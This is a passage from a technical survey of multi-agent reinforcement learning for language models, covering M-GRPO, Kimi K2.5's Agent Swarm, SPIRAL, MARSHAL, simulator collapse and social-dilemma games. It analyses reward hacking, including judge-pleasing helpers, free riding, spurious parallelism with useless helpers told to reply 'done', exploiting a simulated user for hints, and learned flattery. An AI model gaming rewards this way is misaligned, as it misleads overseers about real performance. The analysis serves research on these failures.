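The judge is a language model that grades how well the helper carried out its subtask. An agent whose output breaks the required format gets zero.

Hong and colleagues say it is crucial to balance the helper's reward for the final answer against its reward from the judge's grade. If the final answer counted for too much, the helper would often lose reward for the lead's mistakes, but if the grade did, the helper could learn to please the judge without helping the team. They give no results for other weights.

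The training program computes the lead's advantage as in ordinary GRPO, over eight replays of each question. To compute the helper's advantage, it pools the rewards of all the helper's runs across those replays and normalises them in the same way. Each agent therefore has its own baseline, as in Dr. MAS.

However, the pool mixes different assignments. A helper asked for a film's release date will probably get a better grade than one asked to trace a badly described person, even if both work equally well. AT-GRPO avoids this by sampling several responses to the same prompt, which would take a lot of compute here because each response is a whole search.

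The judge also matters more on hard questions. If all eight replays end in a wrong answer and every output has a valid format, the lead's advantages are zero, but the helper's rewards still differ because the judge's grades differ. The helper can therefore learn from questions the team cannot yet answer. But it learns only from the grades in this case, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences between them.

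### Eight helper runs from every replay

Training software works most easily with batches of a fixed size, so M-GRPO gives every replay the same number of helper runs. The designers choose a number d large enough for about 99% of replays, which was 8 in their experiments. If the lead made fewer than eight calls, the program copies randomly chosen helper runs to reach eight, and if it made more, the program drops some at random. Eight replays always supply 64 helper runs.

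The copies also change the baseline. Suppose there are only two replays and d is 4. In replay 1, the lead makes one call and answers correctly. In replay 2, it makes four calls and answers wrongly. The judge's grades run from 0 to 1.

| Helper run | Judge's grade | Reward | Advantage without copies | Advantage with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay 1, the only call | 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.71 | +0.93 (on each of four copies) |
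| Replay 2, three good calls | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.09 each | −0.64 each |
| Replay 2, one poor call | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.44 | −1.82 |

The copies raise the average reward from 0.52 to about 0.66, because the short replay now counts as much as the long one. Three good reports that were almost neutral now get a clear penalty. Giving each replay equal weight prevents one in which the lead flounders and makes many calls from dominating the baseline. But the copies add no new information, and a single helper run can fill eight of the 64 places. The rule also doesn't cover the case where the lead makes no calls, since there is nothing to copy.

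Hong and colleagues report higher training rewards with this alignment than with an earlier version of their software. The earlier version also trained on rollouts from older copies of the models, so the comparison does not show how much the alignment contributed.

### Training both agents or only the lead

The lead and the helper are separate models on separate groups of processors. After each round, the lead's server writes its rewards to a shared database. The helper's server reads from the database whether the final answer was correct, adds the reward terms for format and from the judge, and updates the helper. The servers never exchange gradients, which makes it practical to train models of different kinds or sizes together.

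In the experiments, both agents started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained first on easy questions to learn the answer format, then on harder ones that an untrained team rarely answered. For comparison, Hong and colleagues also trained a team whose helper was frozen during the second stage, and a single agent that did its own searching.

Joint training gave the highest rewards, followed by training only the lead, and then the single agent. The jointly trained team also stayed ahead of the team with the frozen helper on three web research and tool use benchmarks (GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA). Hong and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. They averaged three test runs of each model, which reduces chance variation in testing but not between training runs.

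The comparison with the single agent is less informative than the one with the frozen helper, because the team used 64 processors and the single agent used 32. The paper states that the single agent had all the helper's tools, but it doesn't state whether the agent also had the lead's reasoning tool.

The reasoning tool made the difference in one of the two published examples, a puzzle about a missing piece of a Rubik's cube. The untrained lead sent the helper to browse the web twice and gave a wrong answer. After training, the lead delegated less, calling the helper once and the reasoning tool twice, and got the answer right.

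The other example is a question about where a species of fish had been found outside its native range. The untrained lead did not tell the helper that pet owners had released the fish, and the team answered with the wrong postcode. The trained lead included this detail in its instructions, and the team answered correctly. Under M-GRPO's reward, the helper in the first attempt would have missed the 0.4 for a correct answer because of the lead's poor instructions.

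### Kimi's frozen helpers

Moonshot applied delegation to a much larger model. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report published in February, describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In its Agent Swarm mode, the lead creates helpers as it needs them and runs them in parallel. According to the launch post on Kimi's website, each task can use up to 100 helpers and 1,500 tool calls.

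The helpers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Training updates only the lead, and treats the helpers' reports like any other input, such as search results. Moonshot says it froze the helpers because the final result doesn't show which of them did well, and because training everything together can be unstable. Freezing the helpers avoids both problems and also prevents them from learning to free ride. The lead can still lose reward because of a helper's mistake, but this should average out over many replays. To save computation, Moonshot began with small helper models and switched to larger ones later.

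Freezing the helper lowered performance in Hong and colleagues' experiments, but their helper had practised only on easy questions before they froze it, so it had more left to learn. Moonshot's helpers came from a model that already had extensive training in using tools, so freezing them may still have been the right choice.

### Too little delegation and too much

*Kimi K2.5* names two ways that training a lead can fail. One is serial collapse, in which the lead stops delegating and does everything itself. This is a case of strategic collapse, and GRPO could cause it. Suppose an untrained lead answers 40% of questions correctly when it works alone but only 20% when it delegates, because it writes poor instructions. Rollouts with delegation then get below-average rewards, and training makes delegation rarer. With practice, the lead might have reached 70% by delegating, but once no rollout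 in a group delegates, GRPO can't compare delegating with working alone.

Moonshot's remedy is a bonus for creating helpers, but this can lead to the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the lead collects the bonus by creating many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists spurious parallelism and free riding among five recurring forms of reward hacking in teams of language models.

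A further term rewards the lead when helpers complete their subtasks. The full reward is

λ₁ × parallel bonus + λ₂ × share of subtasks completed + task reward

where the task reward measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the task reward remains. As the survey notes, Moonshot has not disclosed the exact schedule.

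Once the bonuses have faded, the lead needs some other reason to delegate. Moonshot provides one by limiting what it calls critical steps. These are the lead's own steps plus, for each batch of helpers running at the same time, the steps of the slowest helper:

critical steps = Σ over stages (lead's steps + largest number of steps by any helper in that stage)

For example, if the lead takes one step to start three helpers, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. If the lead divides the same 62 steps of work into 20, 21 and 21, the stage counts as 22. A single agent would need at least 62 steps and might exceed its limit. Moonshot also built training tasks that are hard to finish within the limit without helpers, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts did not tell the lead to work in parallel.

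This measure neither rewards nor penalises the lead for starting pointless helpers. If the lead started 50 more helpers in the second case and each stopped after one step, the stage would still count as 22.

### When useless delegation scores best

A small example shows how the bonuses change what training reinforces. Suppose the parallel bonus is the number of helpers divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1, and both weights are 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The lead attempts a task four times:

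- **Rollout A:** it solves the task alone.
- **Rollout B:** it divides the task among four helpers, which all finish, and combines their work into a correct answer.
- **Rollout C:** it solves the task alone but also starts ten helpers with meaningless instructions, and none of them finishes.
- **Rollout D:** it works alone and fails.

The table gives the total reward and, in brackets, the advantage without the division by the standard deviation.

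| Rollout | Task reward and parallel bonus | Both bonuses | Bonuses faded to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alone, correct | 1.00 (+0.11) | 1.00 (+0.01) | 1 (+0.25) |
| B: four useful helpers, correct | 1.16 (+0.27) | 1.56 (+0.57) | 1 (+0.25) |
| C: ten useless helpers, correct | 1.40 (+0.51) | 1.40 (+0.41) | 1 (+0.25) |
| D: alone, wrong | 0.00 (−0.89) | 0.00 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.75) |

With only the parallel bonus, rollout C earns the highest reward even though its helpers are useless. Adding the completion bonus ranks rollout B, which delegates usefully, first, but C still has a clearly positive advantage, so training would continue to reinforce it. Once both bonuses have faded, the three correct rollouts earn the same reward. The lead then gains nothing by starting useless helpers, but if it already has the habit, training doesn't teach it to stop.

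The completion bonus also depends on what counts as a completed subtask. If the lead in rollout C had told its ten helpers to reply "done", and the program had counted those replies as completed subtasks, the rollout would have earned 1.8 and come first again. The main text of *Kimi K2.5* does not explain how Moonshot checks completion.

### How Kimi's algorithm relates to GRPO

Moonshot does not call its algorithm GRPO, but it also uses a group's average reward as the baseline. There are four differences from the original GRPO formula:

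- The advantage is not divided by the standard deviation.
- The update is averaged over all the tokens generated, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response.
- The clip cuts off the reward's effect on any token whose probability ratio lies outside a set range, even if the advantage would push the ratio back towards 1.
- The drift penalty is the square of the logarithm of that ratio, so it measures drift from the policy that generated the response and not from a frozen reference model.

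Leaving out the division by the standard deviation brings the method close to Dr. GRPO and lets the bonuses' effect shrink with their weights. Suppose all four rollouts fail a task and contain 0, 4, 10 and 0 helpers, and only the parallel bonus applies. Without the division, the rollout with ten helpers gets an advantage of 0.65 × λ₁, which falls from 0.26 to 0.0026 as the weight falls from 0.4 to 0.004. With the division, its advantage would be +1.59 at any weight above zero. The household agent's prediction bonus caused damage in the same way. In ordinary GRPO, Moonshot's fading bonuses should therefore keep their full effect on tasks where all the rollouts succeed or all fail.

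### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared K2.5 with and without helpers on three tests. BrowseComp requires locating facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch requires collecting many pieces of information. The third is Moonshot's own benchmark of very large jobs, such as reading more than 100 documents. Scores are percentages.

| Test | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
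| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

A single agent can achieve much of the gain on BrowseComp without helpers. One that discards its history when its context (the text it can take in at once) fills up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Helpers are useful partly because they read long web pages in their own contexts and send back only the relevant results, and Moonshot describes the swarm as a way of managing context. The gain was also large on Moonshot's own benchmark, but its tasks were designed to suit parallel work.

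The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and this advantage grew as the target score rose. The time saved comes from many helpers working at once, not from less computation.

K2.5 did better with helpers, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from training the lead, because an untrained lead might also have done better with helpers. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, which suggests that the lead didn't fall into serial collapse. The rise in parallel work doesn't rule out spurious parallelism, because useless helpers would raise it too.

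*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, suggests that running more helpers at once does not always save more time. It tested various models as the lead and measured the average number of helpers running at the same time. It also measured speedup, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the greatest speedup with a moderate number. This pattern could arise if a lead starts more helpers than the work requires, or if it divides the work unevenly and has to wait for one slow helper.

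### A small swarm that learned to communicate

Few developers can train a model of Kimi's size, but a basic version of swarm training is now cheap. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a Hugging Face tutorial that Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul published in November, gives an example that runs in about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50. Its four agents have no lead and share one Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each agent holds a number from 1 to 99, and they exchange messages until one submits a list of all four numbers in the right order. The team earns a reward for the result, minus a penalty for the tokens it generates.

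oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the tutorial, gives the results but does not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Over 75 updates, the success rate rose from 6.6% (the average of the first five updates) to 82.3% (the last five). The number of tokens per team fell by 37%, from about 13,000 to 8,000. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems that it had not seen in training, or 81%, so it had not just memorised the training problems. An untrained team that made eight attempts per problem and kept the best solved only 37.5%, and it used about 103,000 tokens to do so.

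The penalty on tokens could have taught the agents to stay silent, much as GRPO in *DecArena* taught agents to send fewer messages without completing more tasks. One difference is that the number-sorting team succeeded in 6.6% of attempts at the start. At that rate, about 42% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, far more than in *DecArena*, so training had successful conversations to reinforce early on. The task is also far simpler, because the four agents only have to share four numbers and they don't have to find out who holds what.

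The tutorial includes a second version for TRL, Hugging Face's open training library. According to oaoage, a team trained with it solved 60.9% of the unseen problems after 50 updates.

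## Competitive games against copies of the same model

Agents on a team usually benefit from the same results, but in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards add up to zero. These games are convenient for training because the rules determine the winner, so developers don't need questions with known answers or a model to judge the result. They do need an opponent, and the easiest opponent to provide is the model itself. In self-play, a model plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

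*SPIRAL* (2025) tested whether self-play in simple games also makes a language model better at maths and science questions, which it never sees during this training. One model played both sides of three games:

- **Tic-tac-toe.**
- **Kuhn poker:** the deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. A player can bet a second chip, and the other must match it or fold.
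- **Simple Negotiation:** the players trade five resources, such as wheat and wood, which are worth different amounts to each of them.

Because the rewards must sum to zero, a trade that benefits both players can't earn both of them a positive reward.

Memorised play is less useful against an opponent that keeps learning. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player with a Queen should fold to a bet if the opponent bets only with a King. Once the copies have learned to fold their Queens, bluffing with a Jack starts to win chips. Once they bluff often enough, matching a bet with a Queen wins chips again.

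### A baseline for each seat

The first and second player often have different chances of winning, even when both are the same model. *SPIRAL* therefore uses role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), which gives each seat in each game its own baseline:

advantage = player's reward − running average of rewards for that seat in that game

After each game, the new average is 95% of the old average plus 5% of the new result. Every token the player wrote during the game gets the same advantage.

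Suppose the player in the first seat wins 70% of games, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1. The first seat's baseline is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the second seat's is −0.4. A single baseline for both seats would be zero, because the two players' rewards sum to zero in every game.

| Result | Advantage with one baseline | Advantage with RAE |
|---|---|---|
| Win from the first seat | +1 | +0.6 |
| Loss from the first seat | −1 | −1.4 |
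| Win from the second seat | +1 | +1.4 |
| Loss from the second seat | −1 | −0.6 |

With RAE, a win from the weaker seat counts for more, and the advantages for each seat average zero. A single baseline shifts the advantage of text by an average of +0.4 in the first seat and −0.4 in the second, regardless of its quality. These shifts would cancel over a very large number of games, but in a limited batch they add noise.

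RAE compares each game with recent games from the same seat, so unlike GRPO it needs no group of replays. It also doesn't divide by a standard deviation. However, its baseline ignores the cards, so a player dealt the Jack in Kuhn poker will usually receive a negative advantage even after playing well. A group of replays with the same deal would account for the bad card.

### Gains on reasoning tests

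The table gives average scores, in per cent, on eight maths and general reasoning tests. The first three models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
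| Qwen3-8B base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation with all five models. The gain on the smallest model is unlikely to be luck, since three training runs averaged 44.5 with a margin of 0.5. The base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that already had further training gained only 1.4 and 2.0. Part of the base models' larger gain may come from learning to reason in an orderly way and finish with a clear answer, which other kinds of training also teach.

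Training the 4-billion-parameter base model directly on 12,000 maths problems raised its average to 46.0, slightly more than the games did. Adding self-play on the games afterwards raised it to 47.9.

*SPIRAL* suggests that the model learned general habits of reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify 290 winning poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because few maths problems call for it. These habits became more common as the maths scores rose, but that doesn't show they caused the improvement.

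### When the written reasoning disappeared

Without RAE, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and some responses contained only a move, such as "bet". The paper is inconsistent about when this happened, giving points between steps 100 and 200. Maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12% around step 150. With RAE, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and the score on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

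A bare "bet" is still a legal move, so this failure might not show up in game results for a while. The single agents in *RAGEN* also wrote less and less as they trained, with little harm to their play in Sokoban. *SPIRAL* shows how such a decline can hurt performance on other tasks.

The updates later shrank to almost nothing, likely because the policy had become nearly certain of each token. Reinforcing a token that already has a probability close to 1 barely changes the parameters. GRPO also gets no learning signal when all rewards are equal, but that was probably not the cause here, because every decided game still has a winner and a loser.

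The comparison run had no baseline. This is a fair test of separate baselines in a zero-sum game, because a shared baseline would be zero anyway. The researchers argue that RAE prevents noisy updates from pushing the policy into degenerate play, but the reduction in noise looks too small to explain such a large difference. In the 70% example, RAE lowers the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.84. In the published self-play results, the first player won 48.7% of games at step 128 and 62.4% at step 400. With wins and losses scored +1 and −1, those rates imply reductions of less than 0.1% and about 6%. The rates combine all three games, so they could hide larger advantages for the first player in one game and the second player in another. RAE may still have prevented the collapse for reasons that the paper doesn't identify.

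### MARSHAL's credit for each turn

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to self-play and trained Qwen3-4B on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and one cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Both players earn +1 for every card the team plays correctly.

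For each turn, the training program adds up the player's rewards from that turn to the end of the game. It then subtracts the average of these sums for the same player position, without dividing by the standard deviation. A group consists of all plays of one game in the batch (128 in these experiments), so the cards can differ within a group, as they do with RAE.

Suppose a Hanabi player takes four turns in each of two games. The rewards after these turns are 1, 0, 1, 1 in game A and 1, 0, 0, 0 in game B.

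| | Game A, turns 1 to 4 | Game B, turns 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward still to come | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Advantage from the final total | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Advantage with MARSHAL | +1.88, +0.88, +0.88, −0.13 | −0.13, −1.13, −1.13, −1.13 |

MARSHAL's advantages differ between turns, so the first turn of game B, which earned a card, is barely penalised. But they also tend to be higher for early turns, which have more reward ahead of them. The last turn of game A earned a card too, yet it gets a slightly negative advantage. Subtracting a separate average for each turn, as MAGRPO does, would give it an advantage of +0.5.

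Yuan and colleagues object to averaging turn by turn because games end at different times, which leaves few results to average for the late turns. They compared MARSHAL with MT-GRPO, which normalises each turn separately. After training on tic-tac-toe, MARSHAL scored 53.7 in that game and MT-GRPO scored 50.1. The gap was larger in the small version of Hanabi, at 50.5 to 36.7. By their account, MT-GRPO also uses only the immediate reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging turn by turn.

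Agents also receive a reward of 0.05 for a valid move, while an invalid move ends the game and brings a penalty of 10. As the formula is written, agents can also earn up to 0.5 each turn for a short response, so they had a direct incentive to write less.

### From games to debates and teamwork

The agent trained on all three games also improved at harder games it had not practised. Its normalised score rose by 28.7 points in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9 points in a harder version of Hanabi. An 8-billion-parameter model improved in the same way. The Hanabi scores come from games between copies of the same agent, so they don't show whether it could cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

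Yuan and colleagues then used the trained models, without further training, in two existing multi-agent systems. In MAD, two agents argue opposite sides of a question. In AutoGen, agents work together on an answer. The table gives average scores on seven maths and science benchmarks. The single-agent tests used different evaluation software, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | Untrained | SPIRAL | Tic-tac-toe only | Kuhn poker only | Hanabi only | All three games |
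|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Debate (MAD) | 72.5 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 76.0 |
| Teamwork (AutoGen) | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 |

Training on all three games gave the best average score in both multi-agent systems, with gains of 3 to 3.5 points. The larger gains highlighted in the paper come from small tests. The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three more problems solved, and the 7.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to 15 more correct answers out of 198. The same model scored lower than the untrained one on GPQA-Diamond when it worked alone.

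According to Yuan and colleagues, competitive games prepare agents for debate, and cooperative games prepare them for teamwork. The scores only partly support this. Of the three agents trained on a single game, the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, did worst in debate, as predicted. But the agent trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, did just as well at teamwork as the Hanabi agent. Leaving Hanabi out of the three-game training lowered the AutoGen average by 1.8 points and the MAD average by 0.7.

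Some of the agents' written reasoning does suggest that they learned to consider their partners. In one AutoGen conversation, another agent gave an answer but left out the marker that ends the conversation, and the agent trained on Hanabi reasoned that its partner might be unsure. Yuan and colleagues also classified the failures in debates on GPQA-Diamond and found that failures of coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input, fell by 11.5%.

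### How much the separate baselines helped

Yuan and colleagues removed their two changes to GRPO one at a time. The table shows normalised scores on the training game and on a harder, related game. Where the paper reports scores separately for the two player positions, the table gives their average.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full method | One advantage for the whole game | One baseline for both players |
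|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | 22.8 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 50.8 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | 63.0 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Small Hanabi | Small Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Small Hanabi | Harder Hanabi | 33.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |

Separate baselines made little difference in Hanabi, where removing them lowered performance by two to three points. Both players receive the same reward for each card and earn similar totals, so their baselines are nearly equal. Yuan and colleagues conclude that separate baselines matter only when the players' rewards are distributed differently. Dr. MAS applies the same principle, but the reward distributions in its cooperative teams differ because some agents act more often than others.

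The results for competitive games are less consistent. The largest effect by far was in Leduc Hold'em, a game the agent had not trained on. In tic-tac-toe, where moving first is an advantage, the agent did better with a single baseline.

None of these agents appears to have collapsed as SPIRAL's model did without RAE, even though using a single baseline for both players in a zero-sum game is almost the same as using none. MARSHAL started from a model already trained in reasoning and used a drift penalty, which SPIRAL left out. Either of these could have kept the written reasoning from disappearing.

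In another test, Yuan and colleagues trained an agent with RAE on their own three games. It scored 24.9 in the small version of Hanabi, compared with 54.3 for MARSHAL. They attribute the gap to RAE's lack of credit for individual turns. But in the table above, removing that credit lowered the Hanabi agent's score by only about two points, so most of the gap must have another cause.

### Opponents that never change

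A fixed opponent seems simpler to train against than one that keeps changing, and it can produce convincing results in the game itself. *SPIRAL* trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on Kuhn poker against different opponents, then gave it the eight reasoning tests.

| Training on Kuhn poker | Average on reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
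| Against itself | 43.4 |

When trained against Gemini, the model won no games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384, but it ended slightly below its starting score on the reasoning tests. The researchers conclude that it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model's win rate against a copy from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

Evenly matched games also provide a stronger training signal. If a learner wins every game or loses every game, its advantages soon fall close to zero, much as they do in GRPO when every response in a group gets the same reward. The benefit of self-play may therefore come partly from even matches, as well as from facing new strategies. An experiment with several fixed opponents of increasing strength could separate these two effects, but *SPIRAL* doesn't include one.

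Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern. An agent trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed search program did better at that game than the self-play agent, but the test opponents included the program it had trained against. The agent did worse than the self-play agent at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. The agent trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent still played that game fairly well, but scored zero in the other five.

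That poker opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which no player can beat on average. This makes it a poor opponent to train against, because several different strategies have exactly the same expected result against it and so earn the same reward on average. This may explain why the agent learned little that was useful elsewhere, but not why it lost the ability to play other games at all, a loss that Yuan and colleagues call a strategic collapse.

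### Simulator collapse

Developers who train conversational assistants face the same problem, because they usually have another language model play the user. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue that training against a single simulated user systematically fails to generalise. The simulator keeps returning to a few typical ways of responding, and the policy learns narrow strategies that exploit the most common one, so it does poorly with other simulators and real people. Yu and colleagues call this simulator collapse and develop a formal theory of it.

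As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assistant that asks people to donate to charity can use either flattery or a careful explanation. Flattery persuades 90% of agreeable users and 10% of the rest, while a careful explanation persuades 70% of both groups.

| Share of agreeable users | Success with flattery | Success with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the simulator) | 86% | 70% |
| 60% (a more varied simulator) | 58% | 70% |
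| 50% (real users) | 50% | 70% |

Training against the first simulator reinforces flattery, although explanation works better with real users. In this example, explanation scores higher as long as the simulator plays agreeable users less than 75% of the time, so the simulator doesn't have to match the real population exactly.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides direct evidence that lack of variety can cause this. It trained agents against the same simulated user at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's wording is). With the more predictable user, the agent's reward rose faster and higher, but it got worse at the actual tasks. It had learned to exploit the simulator's phrasing, for example by prompting it for extra hints. This is reward hacking, and comparing the agents by reward alone would have favored the worse one.

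Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Verbalized Sampling, changes only how the simulator produces responses. The simulator writes out a range of possible responses with their probabilities, and the program draws one, so less typical responses come up more often. The second, Co-Training, trains the policy together with a population of simulators that also learn, so the policy can't adapt to a single fixed simulator.

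Verbalized Sampling and Co-Training were both tested on Persuasion for Good (persuading someone to donate to charity), τ²-bench (customer service) and CooperBench (cooperation between coding agents). Compared with training with a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with unseen partners by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with real users found similar gains. Both methods also kept the policy's behaviour more varied. The 9% and 14% figures are the largest gains reported, so the typical benefit may be smaller.

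Co-Training is the closer of the two to self-play, but a simulated user is harder to train than a game opponent. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's reward is the opposite of the player's. Real users don't try to defeat the assistant, but they aren't always willing to help it either, so a simulator that learns from reward could drift away from how people behave. Training against a buffer of past opponents, which researchers have tried in repeated games, also adds variety, but those opponents all come from the same training run.

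Another approach is to make a single simulator more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 as the simulated user with a model trained for that purpose. The assistant's average score with nine user models not used in its training rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and its score improved with all nine. So a more capable general model is not necessarily a better simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes fine-tuning simulators on messages from real users. It builds on an earlier experiment with the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which an agent trained with a model of human play could coordinate with people.

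## Repeated games in which selfish play pays

Many dealings between agents mix cooperation and competition. Two companies' purchasing agents can both gain from a deal, but each may be able to gain more at the other's expense. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

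In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on repeated games of this kind, with each player earning only its own reward. Every model trained this way became greedy. They then tested a remedy called Advantage Alignment, which encourages a model to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

### Three games with a temptation

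Each game lasts ten rounds, and the players see what happened in earlier rounds.

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** the players repeat the game above. The prompt doesn't name the game, and it calls the two actions A and B.
- **Split No-Comm:** the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 apiece to a player, and both players know all the values. Each asks for a quantity of every item. If they ask for more than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.
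- **Trust-and-Split:** the players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand (rock, paper or scissors), and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message, and then both make their requests. Before the next round, both see the hands and the requests.

In the two splitting games, the players earn the most together if every item goes to whoever values it more. In Trust-and-Split, two players who always split the coins this way earn an average of 50 each per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins worth an average of 5.5 apiece, for an average of 27.5 per round.

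Renaming the actions in the prisoner's dilemma was a sensible precaution, because some of a language model's apparent goodwill may be a response to familiar words. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even if the framing or the payoffs changed. When the actions were called Circle and Square, all four models tested chose erratically between the two.

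### Replays with the same luck

In Trust-and-Split, luck can matter more than good play. A cooperative player earns 100 in a round if it holds the winning hand and nothing if it doesn't. Piche and colleagues therefore form each group from games that share a random seed, so every game in the group has the same hands or item values in the same order.

As in MAGRPO, the training program adds up the player's rewards from each turn onwards, but it gives later rounds slightly less weight. Call this sum G. The advantage is

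A = G − average G for the same player and turn in the group's other games

The method does not divide by the standard deviation. Unlike *SPIRAL*'s running averages, this baseline accounts for a bad deal, because every replay has the same deal. But the seed fixes only the game's random events, so the replays still diverge after the first round.

The study calls this method multi-agent GRPO. One model plays both sides, and training changes only an adapter, a set of added parameters about 0.1% of the model's size.

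### Why defection gets the higher advantage

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma alone show which choice GRPO will reinforce. Suppose both players choose at random in a single round, so all four outcomes are equally likely. A player's mean reward is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. The last two columns show the case where each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, which has a mean of 4.5.

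| Own move, partner's move | Own reward | Advantage | Summed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +0.75 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −2.25 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | +2.75 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −1.25 | 2 | −2.5 |

When each player is trained on its own reward, its advantage averages −0.75 when it cooperates and +0.75 when it defects. GRPO therefore makes defection more likely, even though mutual cooperation has a positive advantage and mutual defection a negative one. When each player is trained on the sum of both players' rewards, the averages are +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so GRPO makes cooperation more likely.

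The push towards defection does not depend on the partner choosing at random. If the partner cooperates with probability q, then compared with defecting, cooperating

- costs the player 1 + q;
- gives the partner an extra 4 − q.

An agent's own reward reflects only what it loses by cooperating. The summed reward also includes what the other agent gains, so cooperating raises it by 3 − 2q, which is always at least 1. Having the same model play both sides doesn't make own rewards favour cooperation, because each side's update treats the other side's move as given.

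Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because the partner can retaliate. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30, while one who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

But the partner has to retaliate fairly reliably. Suppose both players cooperate about half the time. A player who defects then gains 1.5 in the current round. If defecting lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by d, the player loses 3.5 × d in that round. Ignoring later rounds, defecting gives a net gain if d is less than 1.5/3.5, or about 43 percentage points. A model that reacts only mildly to defection will therefore train its partner to defect. As both sides defect more, GRPO also has fewer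 cooperative games to compare.

### Comparing the two players with each other

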